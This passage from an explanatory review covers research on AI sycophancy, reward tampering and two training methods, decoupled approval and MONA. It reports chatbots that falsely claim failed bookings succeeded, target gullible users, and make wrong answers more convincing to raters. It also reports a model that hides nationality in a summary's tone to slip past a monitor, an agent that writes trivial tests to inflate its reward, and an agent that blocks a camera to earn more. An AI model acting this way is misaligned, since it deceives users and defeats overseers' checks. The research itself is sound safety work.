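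Shapira and colleagues offer an explanation for mixed results of this kind. Under weak training, agreement with false beliefs increases if agreeing answers have a higher average score than corrections, and whether they do can vary by prompt. Corrections can have the higher average score even when raters pick agreement more often, because the Bradley-Terry model works with the logarithm of the odds. Suppose an agreeing answer beats each of nine corrections 60% of the time but beats a tenth, excellent correction only 1% of the time. Raters then pick agreement in 54% of comparisons. In log-odds, the nine wins add about 3.6 in total and the one loss subtracts 4.6, so the corrections have the higher average score.

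To measure how often reward models score agreement above correction, the researchers used factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges a right one. For each prompt, they instructed a chatbot to write 64 answers that agreed with the user's mistake and 64 that corrected it, then scored them all with publicly available reward models. The agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30 to 40% of prompts. On those prompts, best-of-N sampling made sycophancy more common as N grew, while on the others it made sycophancy less common. This is good evidence that these reward models can cause sycophancy, though they scored corrections higher on average on most prompts.

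Agreement isn't always a fault, because the user may be right. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, therefore separate agreement that the context supports from agreement where the user needed correcting. They used an AI grader to analyse three public datasets of human choices. The grader's labels matched the majority of human judges on about 92% of a sample of 299 answers. The table gives the share of comparisons in which the preferred answer was more agreeable, minus the share in which it was less agreeable.

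| Dataset | Who chose | All claims | Valid factual claims | Invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Crowdworkers in the role of a user | +10.6% | +14.5% | +3.4% |
| Chatbot Arena | Members of the public using the site | +8.6% | +14.2% | +23.4% |
| Community Alignment | Annotators in five countries | +1.5% | +4.1% | −2.3% |

Raters in all three datasets favoured agreement, but the preference was weak and often strongest where agreement was appropriate. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the results weaken the simple explanation that human feedback teaches chatbots to flatter because people generally like flattery. They add that a chatbot trained on many valid claims might still learn a broader association between agreement and reward. The weak average preference also offers limited reassurance, because training can turn a 55% preference into behaviour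 that occurs 93% of the time.

The differences between the datasets suggest that it matters who approves and in what role. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that reward models become more sycophantic when the people who write the prompts also rate the answers, because they may believe the mistakes in their own prompts. Chatbot Arena, where users vote on answers to their own prompts, leans by far the most towards endorsing invalid moral claims. That fits the conjecture but barely tests it, because the datasets differ in many other ways.

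### Answers that deceive raters

A chatbot can endorse misconceptions that raters like without being any better at hiding its mistakes. Wen and colleagues tested whether RLHF also teaches chatbots to hide them. They used RLHF to train one language model to answer questions about long stories and another to write short programs, and asked people to judge each model's output from before and after the training. For the stories, 35 experienced readers had three minutes per question and could consult the text. For the programs, ten students had ten minutes per program and could run their own tests.

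The readers and students approved of more answers after RLHF, but the answers were barely more accurate. The share of wrong answers that people accepted as right rose sharply:

| Task and reward | Before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Stories, reward model for this task | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Stories, general reward model | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, two simplest tests as reward | 29.6% | 47.9% |

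The trained story model invented more convincing evidence, including statistics, and defended wrong answers more consistently. The trained programming model wrote code that was harder to read and passed the tests the students thought of, even when the code was wrong. When Wen and colleagues rewarded actual correctness instead, the resulting models misled people much less often.

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found serious problems in the code behind this study. The training software had cut the stories to a small fraction of their length. When the researchers had GPT-4o check the shortened versions, about 86 to 88% didn't contain enough information to answer the question. The reward models received none of the story text. The model being trained usually could not find the right answer, and the reward model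 could not recognise one, so training could reward little besides sounding convincing.

The critics then repeated the training that used the general reward model, this time with a newer language model and with the full stories available to both models. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they trained the newer model with part of the text missing again, it learned little, but its accuracy no longer fell as its reward rose, which suggests that the original result also depended on the choice of model. They didn't repeat the tests on people, the training with the task-specific reward model, or the programming experiment, where the software had cut off around a third of the problems.

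According to the critics, Wen and colleagues consider it realistic that the reward models had limited information, because human evaluators often lack information too. That defence is partly right. Real people accepted more wrong answers from the trained models, so the study does show that training a model to satisfy a judge who can't check the facts can make its errors more convincing to others. It does not show that ordinary RLHF does this, because a competent developer would normally let the reward model see the text it is judging. The critics accept that training on human feedback gives chatbots an incentive to mislead, and only doubt that this experiment measures how strong that incentive is.

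### When users keep supplying new ratings

Developers can also train a chatbot on ratings from its own users, such as a thumbs-up or thumbs-down on an answer. These ratings are free and keep arriving, so developers can repeatedly retrain the chatbot on its latest conversations. This means the chatbot has already talked to the people who rate it.

With fresh ratings, the chatbot again maximises A(h_a, o_a). It may accept a poor rating at first if the user changes and gives better ones later, as when the AI showed Bob conspiracy theories. A frozen reward model fitted to people who disliked such answers would keep giving them low scores, even if the user came to like them.

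*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tested repeated retraining of this kind. Other language models played the users, who talked to a chatbot and then rated it. The chatbot was Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that its developer had already trained to behave safely. After each round of conversations, the researchers trained it on the best-rated and worst-rated ones, then started again with the new version.

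In one scenario, users asked the chatbot to book a ticket, but the booking tool failed. The users couldn't see the failure and gave poor ratings when the chatbot admitted it. The chatbot learned to claim that the booking had succeeded, or to make users doubt that they wanted to travel, for example by mentioning the weather in New York. In another scenario, users who wanted to do something harmful, such as abuse drugs, gave good ratings when the chatbot encouraged them, and it learned to do so. It also learned to agree strongly with extreme political opinions.

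The scenario closest to Bob's case involved users who were undecided about a harmful act, such as trying smoking. If they went ahead, the simulation gave them a pleasant experience, and they tended to rate the rest of the conversation more highly. The chatbot learned to leave out the drawbacks, and many more users went ahead. It raised its later ratings by first changing the users' situation and mood, not just by pleasing them as they were. Williams and colleagues admit that this set-up is unrealistic. It shows that training can produce such a strategy when the feedback rewards it, but it doesn't show that real users' feedback would reward it.

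The chatbot could also target particular users. In the drug-abuse scenario, the researchers made only 2% of users give good ratings for harmful encouragement, and described those users as gullible or dependent on the chatbot. It learned to encourage them while giving everyone else appropriate advice. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language showed no difference from the original model. A developer who looked only at average behaviour would probably have missed the problem.

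This kind of targeting requires information about the rater. A chatbot normally has no information about the paid raters behind a reward model, so training can teach it only what works on them as a group. But users reveal a lot about themselves in conversation. Williams and colleagues therefore think user feedback is easier to exploit, though they expect some of the same problems with paid raters.

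Most of the conversations in these experiments lasted only one or two exchanges. Training over as many as ten was unstable and did not increase harmful behaviour much. Better methods could make longer plans to influence people possible, but these experiments don't show that.

### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week at the time.

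OpenAI combined several changes that had looked beneficial when it tested them separately, including an extra reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In its early assessment, the company said that together the changes weakened its main reward, which had been holding sycophancy in check. It added that the user ratings probably made the sycophancy worse, because they sometimes favour agreeable answers.

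The company then used approval again to decide whether to release the update. It gave the new model to a small group of users, who seemed to like it. Its automated tests also looked good, but none of the tests it used to approve releases measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway because users had responded well. It later called this the wrong decision. If a company uses the same people's approval both to train a chatbot and to decide whether to release it, it is likely to miss any flaw those people approve of.

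This is the clearest case of a widely used product becoming more sycophantic after training on its users' approval. The cause is still uncertain, because OpenAI changed several things at once and published no figures on how much each contributed. The case is evidence that the model told users what they liked to hear, but nothing in the company's account indicates that it had learned to change what users wanted to get higher ratings.

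In a shorter statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and said it would instead weight long-term satisfaction heavily. That should help with answers that, like clickbait, please people briefly and disappoint them later. But a chatbot rated after six months has had six months to influence the person rating it. Alice, whose assistant soothed her worries until she was content to eat badly, would have given it a good long-term rating.

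OpenAI also said that in some cases ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations can make sycophancy worse, although it had no evidence of a broad effect. Bhattacharjee and colleagues have since measured a similar effect by giving 14 models a short profile of the user immediately before the user's message. The models agreed inappropriately about seven percentage points more often with the profile than without it. The models weren't trained further in this experiment, so it doesn't show how they came to respond this way, but it does suggest that knowing more about an approver makes it easier to tell her what she wants to hear.

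### Advice that changes how people judge themselves

Researchers can test whether sycophantic answers change people without training a chatbot to change them. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) first measured how often 11 current models endorsed what users had done. The models did so about 50% more often than people who answered the same kinds of questions. The researchers also gave the models 2,000 posts from a forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they behaved badly. The forum had decided that every one of these writers was in the wrong, but the models sided with the writer 51% of the time.

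In one experiment, researchers randomly assigned 800 people to discuss a real conflict from their lives with either an AI set up to be sycophantic or one set up not to be, for eight rounds. Afterwards, people who had talked to the sycophantic version rated themselves about 25% higher on how right they had been and were about 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. They also rated its answers 9% higher in quality, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again. An experiment in which 804 people read about imaginary conflicts found larger effects on their judgements.

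Cheng and colleagues added a third experiment in the version they published in *Science* (2026), bringing the total number of participants to 2,405. They report that a single interaction reduced people's willingness to take responsibility.

A conversation can therefore change how someone judges her own conduct and also earn the AI a better rating. An AI needs both effects to gain from influencing people. The experiments don't establish that the changed judgements caused the better ratings, since people may just have enjoyed the agreement. Because the researchers compared two AIs, part of the difference may also come from the other AI persuading people that they had been more at fault. The conversations changed people's opinion of one conflict and what they intended to do about it, not their lasting tastes or values, which is a much smaller change than making a programmer want iron.

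The researchers also built the difference between these AIs deliberately, rather than training the AIs to produce the effect. Cheng and colleagues argue that sycophancy could arise without anyone intending it, since users' good ratings would reward it in later training. That is a reasonable worry, particularly after the GPT-4o update, but their experiments cover only the ratings, not the later training. Williams and colleagues included both steps, but with simulated users whose reactions the researchers had partly chosen.

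### What developers say about pleasing users

OpenAI's policy is to treat users' approval as one piece of evidence about an answer, rather than as the goal. It says that its Model Spec, a published document describing how its models should behave, explicitly discourages sycophancy. When choosing rewards for training, it considers whether answers are correct, helpful, safe and consistent with the Model Spec, as well as whether users like them. In reinforcement learning, however, the rewards are added up, and a thumbs-up for flattery adds as much to the total as one for good advice.

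After withdrawing the GPT-4o update, OpenAI promised to block future releases over problems with a model's behaviour even if users in its trials liked the model. It also said it was responsible for interpreting user feedback correctly. This treats users' approval as evidence of good behaviour, which should count for less when there is reason to doubt its reliability. But the company acknowledged that stating its goals was not enough without good tests of whether its models met them.

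Developers can also write down the values they want and have another AI judge answers by them, so that the reward depends less on what raters like. Anthropic did some of this for Claude 2, whose reward model learned from human judgements of helpfulness and AI judgements of harmlessness. But an AI judge can also reward flattery if flattery seems to fit the values on its list. Bhattacharjee and colleagues selected 20 values that might have this effect, including empathy, supportiveness and social harmony. In separate runs, they trained a small model with judges told to emphasise these values and with judges told to play them down. After 1,000 steps, emphasising the values had produced about three percentage points more inappropriate agreement than playing them down. Randomly chosen values had effects in both directions.

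## Training methods that keep the agent from influencing its own ratings

Even with a better reward, training makes the agent more likely to repeat an action that gets a high rating, including one that raised the rating by interfering with the device that records it or winning over the person who gives it. Two methods try to remove this effect, whatever the rating measures. Decoupled approval credits a rating to an action the agent may not have taken. MONA gives an action no credit for ratings that arrive later.

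### Asking about one action and taking another

In *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (2020), Uesato, Kumar and colleagues consider a personal assistant that learns to maximise its user's reported satisfaction and might therefore make him easier to satisfy. The assistant could instead describe each action and wait for a rating before taking it. An action that tampers with ratings would then be rated before it could affect anything. But someone would have to be available to rate every action.

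Decoupled approval aims for the same effect without the wait. At each moment, the agent draws two actions independently from its policy, the rule that gives the probability of each action in its present situation s. It carries out one of them, a, and asks for a rating of the other, k, which is called the query. The rating covers the query's long-term consequences, so the agent doesn't need to add up later ratings. If θ stands for the adjustable numbers in the policy, α for the size of each adjustment and d̃ for the rating that reaches the agent, the update is

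$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha\,\tilde d\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(k \mid s)$$

The last term is the direction to move θ to make k more likely. A high rating therefore makes the agent choose k more often, and the action it carried out, a, doesn't appear in the rule. Replacing k with a would turn the rule back into a standard reinforcement learning method.

One of the paper's examples has two actions, which we can call working and pressing a button. The person's real approval is 1 for working and 0 for pressing, but pressing adds 10 to whatever rating reaches the agent next:

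| | Query about working | Query about pressing |
|---|---|---|
| Agent works | 1 | 0 |
| Agent presses | 11 | 10 |

An ordinary agent is rated only for what it does. It gets 1 for working and 10 for pressing the button, so it learns to press. Under decoupled approval, if the agent presses with probability p, the average rating is 1 + 10p for a query about working and 10p for a query about pressing. Working therefore averages 1 more than pressing, whatever p is. If training adjusts the log-odds of pressing, the average change per step is 9αp(1 − p) for the ordinary agent and −αp(1 − p) for the decoupled one. When p is 0.5, the log-odds rise by 2.25α for the ordinary agent and fall by 0.25α for the decoupled one. In 100 runs from random starting points, the decoupled agent favoured working more than 80% of the time in 95 runs, and the ordinary agent did so in none.

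Christiano's Arthur got the same protection by comparing all his options using one estimate of Hugh's condition. Decoupled approval builds that comparison into the training rule, so the agent doesn't need to model Hugh.

Drawing the actions separately isn't always enough. Uesato and colleagues also adapted Q-learning, in which the agent keeps a running estimate of the rating each action brings. An agent's habits change during training, and in periods when it often presses the button, it also often asks about pressing, so pressing receives a disproportionate share of the inflated ratings. The adapted version favoured working in only 15% of runs. When the researchers gave extra weight to ratings of actions that the agent rarely asks about, the figure rose to 98%.

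### The kinds of tampering it covers

The guarantee assumes that the rating reaching the agent has the form

$$\tilde d = \delta(s,k) + c_{s'}$$

Here δ(s, k) is the person's real approval of k in situation s, and c depends only on the situation s′ that follows the action the agent took. The added amount can be enormous, but it must be the same for every query. Its effects on the policy then cancel out on average, so the expected update equals the one from untampered approval.

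This protects the channel that carries the rating from the person to the agent and, to some extent, the person too. An action that puts Hugh in a good mood and adds 0.2 to all his ratings fits the formula, so the agent gains nothing from it, but an action that changes which things Hugh prefers doesn't fit. Uesato and colleagues accept that their assumption is too strong for many real settings, and they single out "self-aggrandizing actions", which raise the ratings of queries about those same actions.

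Hacking Hugh's mind, in the earlier example, is an action of this kind. Before the hack he rates doing nothing at 0.9 and the hack at 0.1, and afterwards he rates them at 0.2 and 1. Suppose the agent hacks him 1% of the time and he recovers after each rating. A query about doing nothing then gets an average rating of 0.893, and a query about the hack gets 0.109, so training makes the hack rarer still. As with Arthur, the hack would get the higher average rating only if the agent already chose it more than half the time. Uesato and colleagues suspect that the protection often holds when self-aggrandizing actions are rare enough, but they haven't proved it.

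The calculation depends on Hugh recovering. If a single hack changed him for good, every later query would compare 0.2 with 1, and training would favour hacking from then on. Engineers can't reset Hugh after each run as they can a simulation.

### Apples, blocks and a tampering detector

To test the method, Uesato and colleagues used a simulated three-dimensional room in which an agent collects apples. Small apples are worth 1 point, and a large one behind a locked door is worth 10. The room also contains pairs of blocks, and the distance between the blocks in a pair encodes the feedback the agent will receive. The agent can therefore change its own feedback by pushing or throwing a block. A program trained on the true rewards supplied the approval in place of a person. Its approval was well informed about the task and followed fixed standards, but did not take tampering into account.

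| Training method | Episodes with tampering | Average true score |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| The same, with a penalty for detected tampering | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval of the action taken | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval | 6% | 13.7 |
| Rewards the agent couldn't affect | 6% | 14.8 |

An agent whose rewards don't depend on the blocks has no reason to move them, so the 6% in the last row presumably comes from accidents. Decoupled approval matched that rate but scored slightly lower. The Q-learning version tampered in 12% of episodes, compared with 26% without decoupling. Each figure is an average of only two training runs. In a separate test on 1,000 small, randomly generated problems, decoupled approval reached at least 80% of the approver's own score on every problem, while approval of the action taken reached that level on 35% of them.

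The penalty for detected tampering resembles the lists of forbidden methods that Yudkowsky thought an AI would get around. In tests, the detector caught every case of tampering by an agent that hadn't trained against it. An agent that did train against it learned to move the two blocks alternately, a little at a time, and tampered undetected in 46% of episodes.

Decoupling made little difference in another apple-collecting task, where every agent trained on approval tampered in at most 3% of episodes. The researchers attribute this to the approver, which they had trained to avoid tampering. Decoupling seems to matter most when the approver can't recognise tampering.

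### MONA and the value of a short horizon

Decoupled approval already has the agent consider only the rating of a single action. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), a paper from a Google DeepMind team, keeps that short horizon, drops the separate query, and tests the resulting method, "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", on language models. Filan (2025), introducing an interview with co-author David Lindner, describes the method as short-sightedly optimising actions against a person's sense of whether those actions are generally good.

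In ordinary reinforcement learning, an action gets credit for the immediate reward and for all the rewards that follow. Under MONA, the agent in situation s chooses the action a that maximises

$$r^I(s,a) + r^A(s,a)$$

where r^I is the immediate reward and r^A is an overseer's judgement of how much the action improves future prospects. The agent can still learn long plans, but only by taking steps that the overseer expects to be useful. It gains nothing from a step whose benefit comes from a later trick that the overseer doesn't foresee. Farquhar and colleagues call such tricks multi-step reward hacks. They need at least two steps, none of which would earn the high reward alone.

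In one experiment, a language model wrote ten tests for a small program and then wrote the program. It received a small reward if the tests were valid and correct, and a reward ten times as large if the program passed them. Neither reward depended on whether the tests covered the problem properly. For a program that recognises isosceles triangles, the model could write ten tests whose correct answer is "yes", then submit a program that always answers "yes". Ordinary training taught the model to write such easy tests. Its measured reward was high, but its programs did badly on tests it hadn't written. MONA used the same rewards but gave the model's choice of tests no credit for making the next step easier. With MONA, the model earned a lower measured reward but wrote better programs.

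In another test, a model summarised a loan application and then accepted or rejected it using only the summary. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the correct answer, while income and expenses predicted it 70% of the time. With 1 point for each correct answer and −1 for each wrong one, a model that ignored nationality could average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. The model trained with MONA scored about that. The model trained the ordinary way scored higher without alerting the monitor, because it had learned to hide nationality in the tone of the summary. It wrote that a Welsh teacher who earned $61,468 and spent $61,113 had "a very low debt-to-income ratio", but that an otherwise identical English teacher had very little disposable income. When the researchers switched only the nationalities, the ordinary model's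 results fell sharply, while the MONA model's didn't change.

The last test used a 4 × 4 grid where an agent pushes boxes into a hole. The designers wanted only one box in the hole, but the agent got a point for each. A camera ended the episode when it detected a box going in, so the agent could earn more by first blocking the camera with a box. In the neural network version, the agent learned to do this in two of three ordinary training runs. With MONA, the agent learned to push in a single box. When the researchers started from a policy that always blocked the camera, MONA training also removed that behavior, so the method doesn't work merely by keeping the agent from discovering it.

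The horizon can be longer than one step, and the researchers tested longer ones in the grid. With accurate approval, the agent did the task as intended when it looked only one step ahead, but it began to block the camera as the horizon grew. With inaccurate approval, the agent needed a longer horizon to do the task at all, but some horizons still gave good results without hacking. The agent could safely look further ahead when blocking the camera took more boxes. Designers outside a toy world won't know how many steps the worst trick would take, so they would have to guess a safe horizon cautiously.

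### What the short horizon costs

Agents trained with MONA nearly always earn less measured reward than ordinarily trained agents, because they aren't trained to maximise the total. In the loan test, the MONA agent earned less because it didn't use nationality. In the programming test, it did better at the real task, so its lower measured reward didn't matter. MONA does have a real drawback when an agent could have found a good strategy that its overseer wouldn't understand. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of a move by the Go program AlphaGo that baffled experts and turned out to be brilliant. A MONA agent would probably not have learned it, because no overseer would have rated it highly in advance.

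An agent trained with MONA can still do better than its overseer. Farquhar and colleagues prove that if the overseer rates each action by how well an expert would do after it, an agent that always picks the best-rated action earns at least as much reward as the expert. They developed MONA for systems whose strategies people can no longer follow, and don't recommend it for the systems of early 2025, whose reward hacks they thought developers could usually detect and fix.

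Showing the overseer how things turn out, in order to recover some of the lost performance, can let the agent influence its ratings again. In the loan test, the researchers tried rating each summary by what a fixed copy of the model decided after reading it. The summaries soon encoded nationality again, since their tone influenced the copy. Using better forecasters might not solve the problem. Traders in a prediction market could notice the hidden nationality and correctly forecast a high reward, and an overseer who relied on their forecast would approve of the summary without knowing why it was good.

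This complicates the argument for better-informed approvers. An approver who learns that a summary contains a hidden signal can object to it, but learning only that the summary will score well makes them more likely to approve it. MONA depends on an overseer who judges whether a step makes sense, and a forecast of the score doesn't help them judge that.

There is little evidence from outside the original team. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, reanalysed the team's published data for the box-pushing grid and confirmed that the ordinary agent blocked the camera 91.5% of the time and the MONA agent never did, but this involved no new training. Heath then replaced the perfect approver with learned ones, which estimated how likely an action was to belong to intended behaviour or to hacking. With the best of these, the agent never hacked, but it did the task as intended only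 11.9% of the time, compared with 99.9% under perfect approval. These runs were mostly single attempts with at most 3,072 training steps, whereas the original used about a million. As Heath acknowledges, an agent that rarely gets anything done has little chance to hack, so the result doesn't show whether a learned approver would stop a competent agent from hacking.

### When one step is enough

MONA removes the incentive to act now in order to get high ratings later. For example, the AI would have no reason to turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist, because the first step earns −100 and the later gains don't count. MONA should also have removed the chatbot's reason to encourage undecided users to smoke, but not its reason to encourage drug users who gave good ratings immediately.

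The agent also still has an incentive to influence the rating of its current step. Farquhar and colleagues prove that under MONA the agent can gain by controlling the situation its action produces and the approval that follows, but not by controlling anything later. They say it could still try to convince a rater that an action will turn out well.

The timing of a rating can matter a lot, as in the case of the programmer who comes to love iron. Suppose the AI operates on him in one step and he then rates that step by its long-term prospects. He approves because he now looks forward to a world full of iron, so the AI is rewarded for the operation immediately, before it has made any iron. If he had rated the operation beforehand, he would have rejected it. A short horizon alone therefore doesn't determine when the rating is made, and the designers also have to collect it before the action takes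 effect.

The apple experiments provide some evidence of this weakness. The agents that received approval for the action they took had a short horizon but no decoupling, much like MONA. They didn't seek out chances to tamper, but when they came across a block on their way to an apple, they often threw it to raise their feedback and then carried on. Decoupling reduced this tampering. But all the agents in these experiments moved in tiny steps, and Uesato and colleagues expect real systems to choose between much larger actions, any of which might include a whole sequence of tampering.

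Farquhar and colleagues advise making each step too short to do unacceptable harm and short enough for the overseer to evaluate accurately. They regard this as a strong constraint for a very capable system, and they don't know how short the steps would have to be. If a single sentence could persuade the overseer, even the shortest useful step might be too long.

Most chatbot training on human ratings already judges one answer at a time, so it has MONA's short horizon, yet it still produces flattery. Decoupling wouldn't help much either. A robot can ask about pressing a button without pressing it, but a rater has to read a chatbot's answer to judge it, so if the answer is persuasive, the query itself influences her. The guarantee for decoupled approval then fails, because it assumes that the amount added to the rating doesn't depend on the query.

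### An approver who is wrong from the start

Both methods depend on someone's untampered approval being worth following. Decoupled approval reproduces that approval on average, including its mistakes. If a guest would rate a slowly poisonous soup at 9 and a harmless one at 7, the poisonous soup still scores 2 points higher, no matter how well the channel works.

Overseers can be ignorant without doing this kind of damage. In the programming experiment, the reward for writing tests ignored whether they covered the problem, but the model trained with MONA still didn't learn the trick, because the reward didn't favour easy tests. If the overseer had preferred easy tests, perhaps because they were quicker to read, training with MONA would have taught the model to write them. The raters who slightly preferred agreement to correction made this more harmful kind of mistake, and neither method would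 have stopped training from making the chatbot more agreeable.

A short horizon at least weakens the incentive for lock-in. If Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the AI starts, an AI trained with MONA on his approval would show him conspiracy theories, as it would under the dated restriction. But it would gain nothing from keeping his future ratings high, so it would have no reason to prevent his recovery unless Bob also approved of preventing it when asked about the long term.
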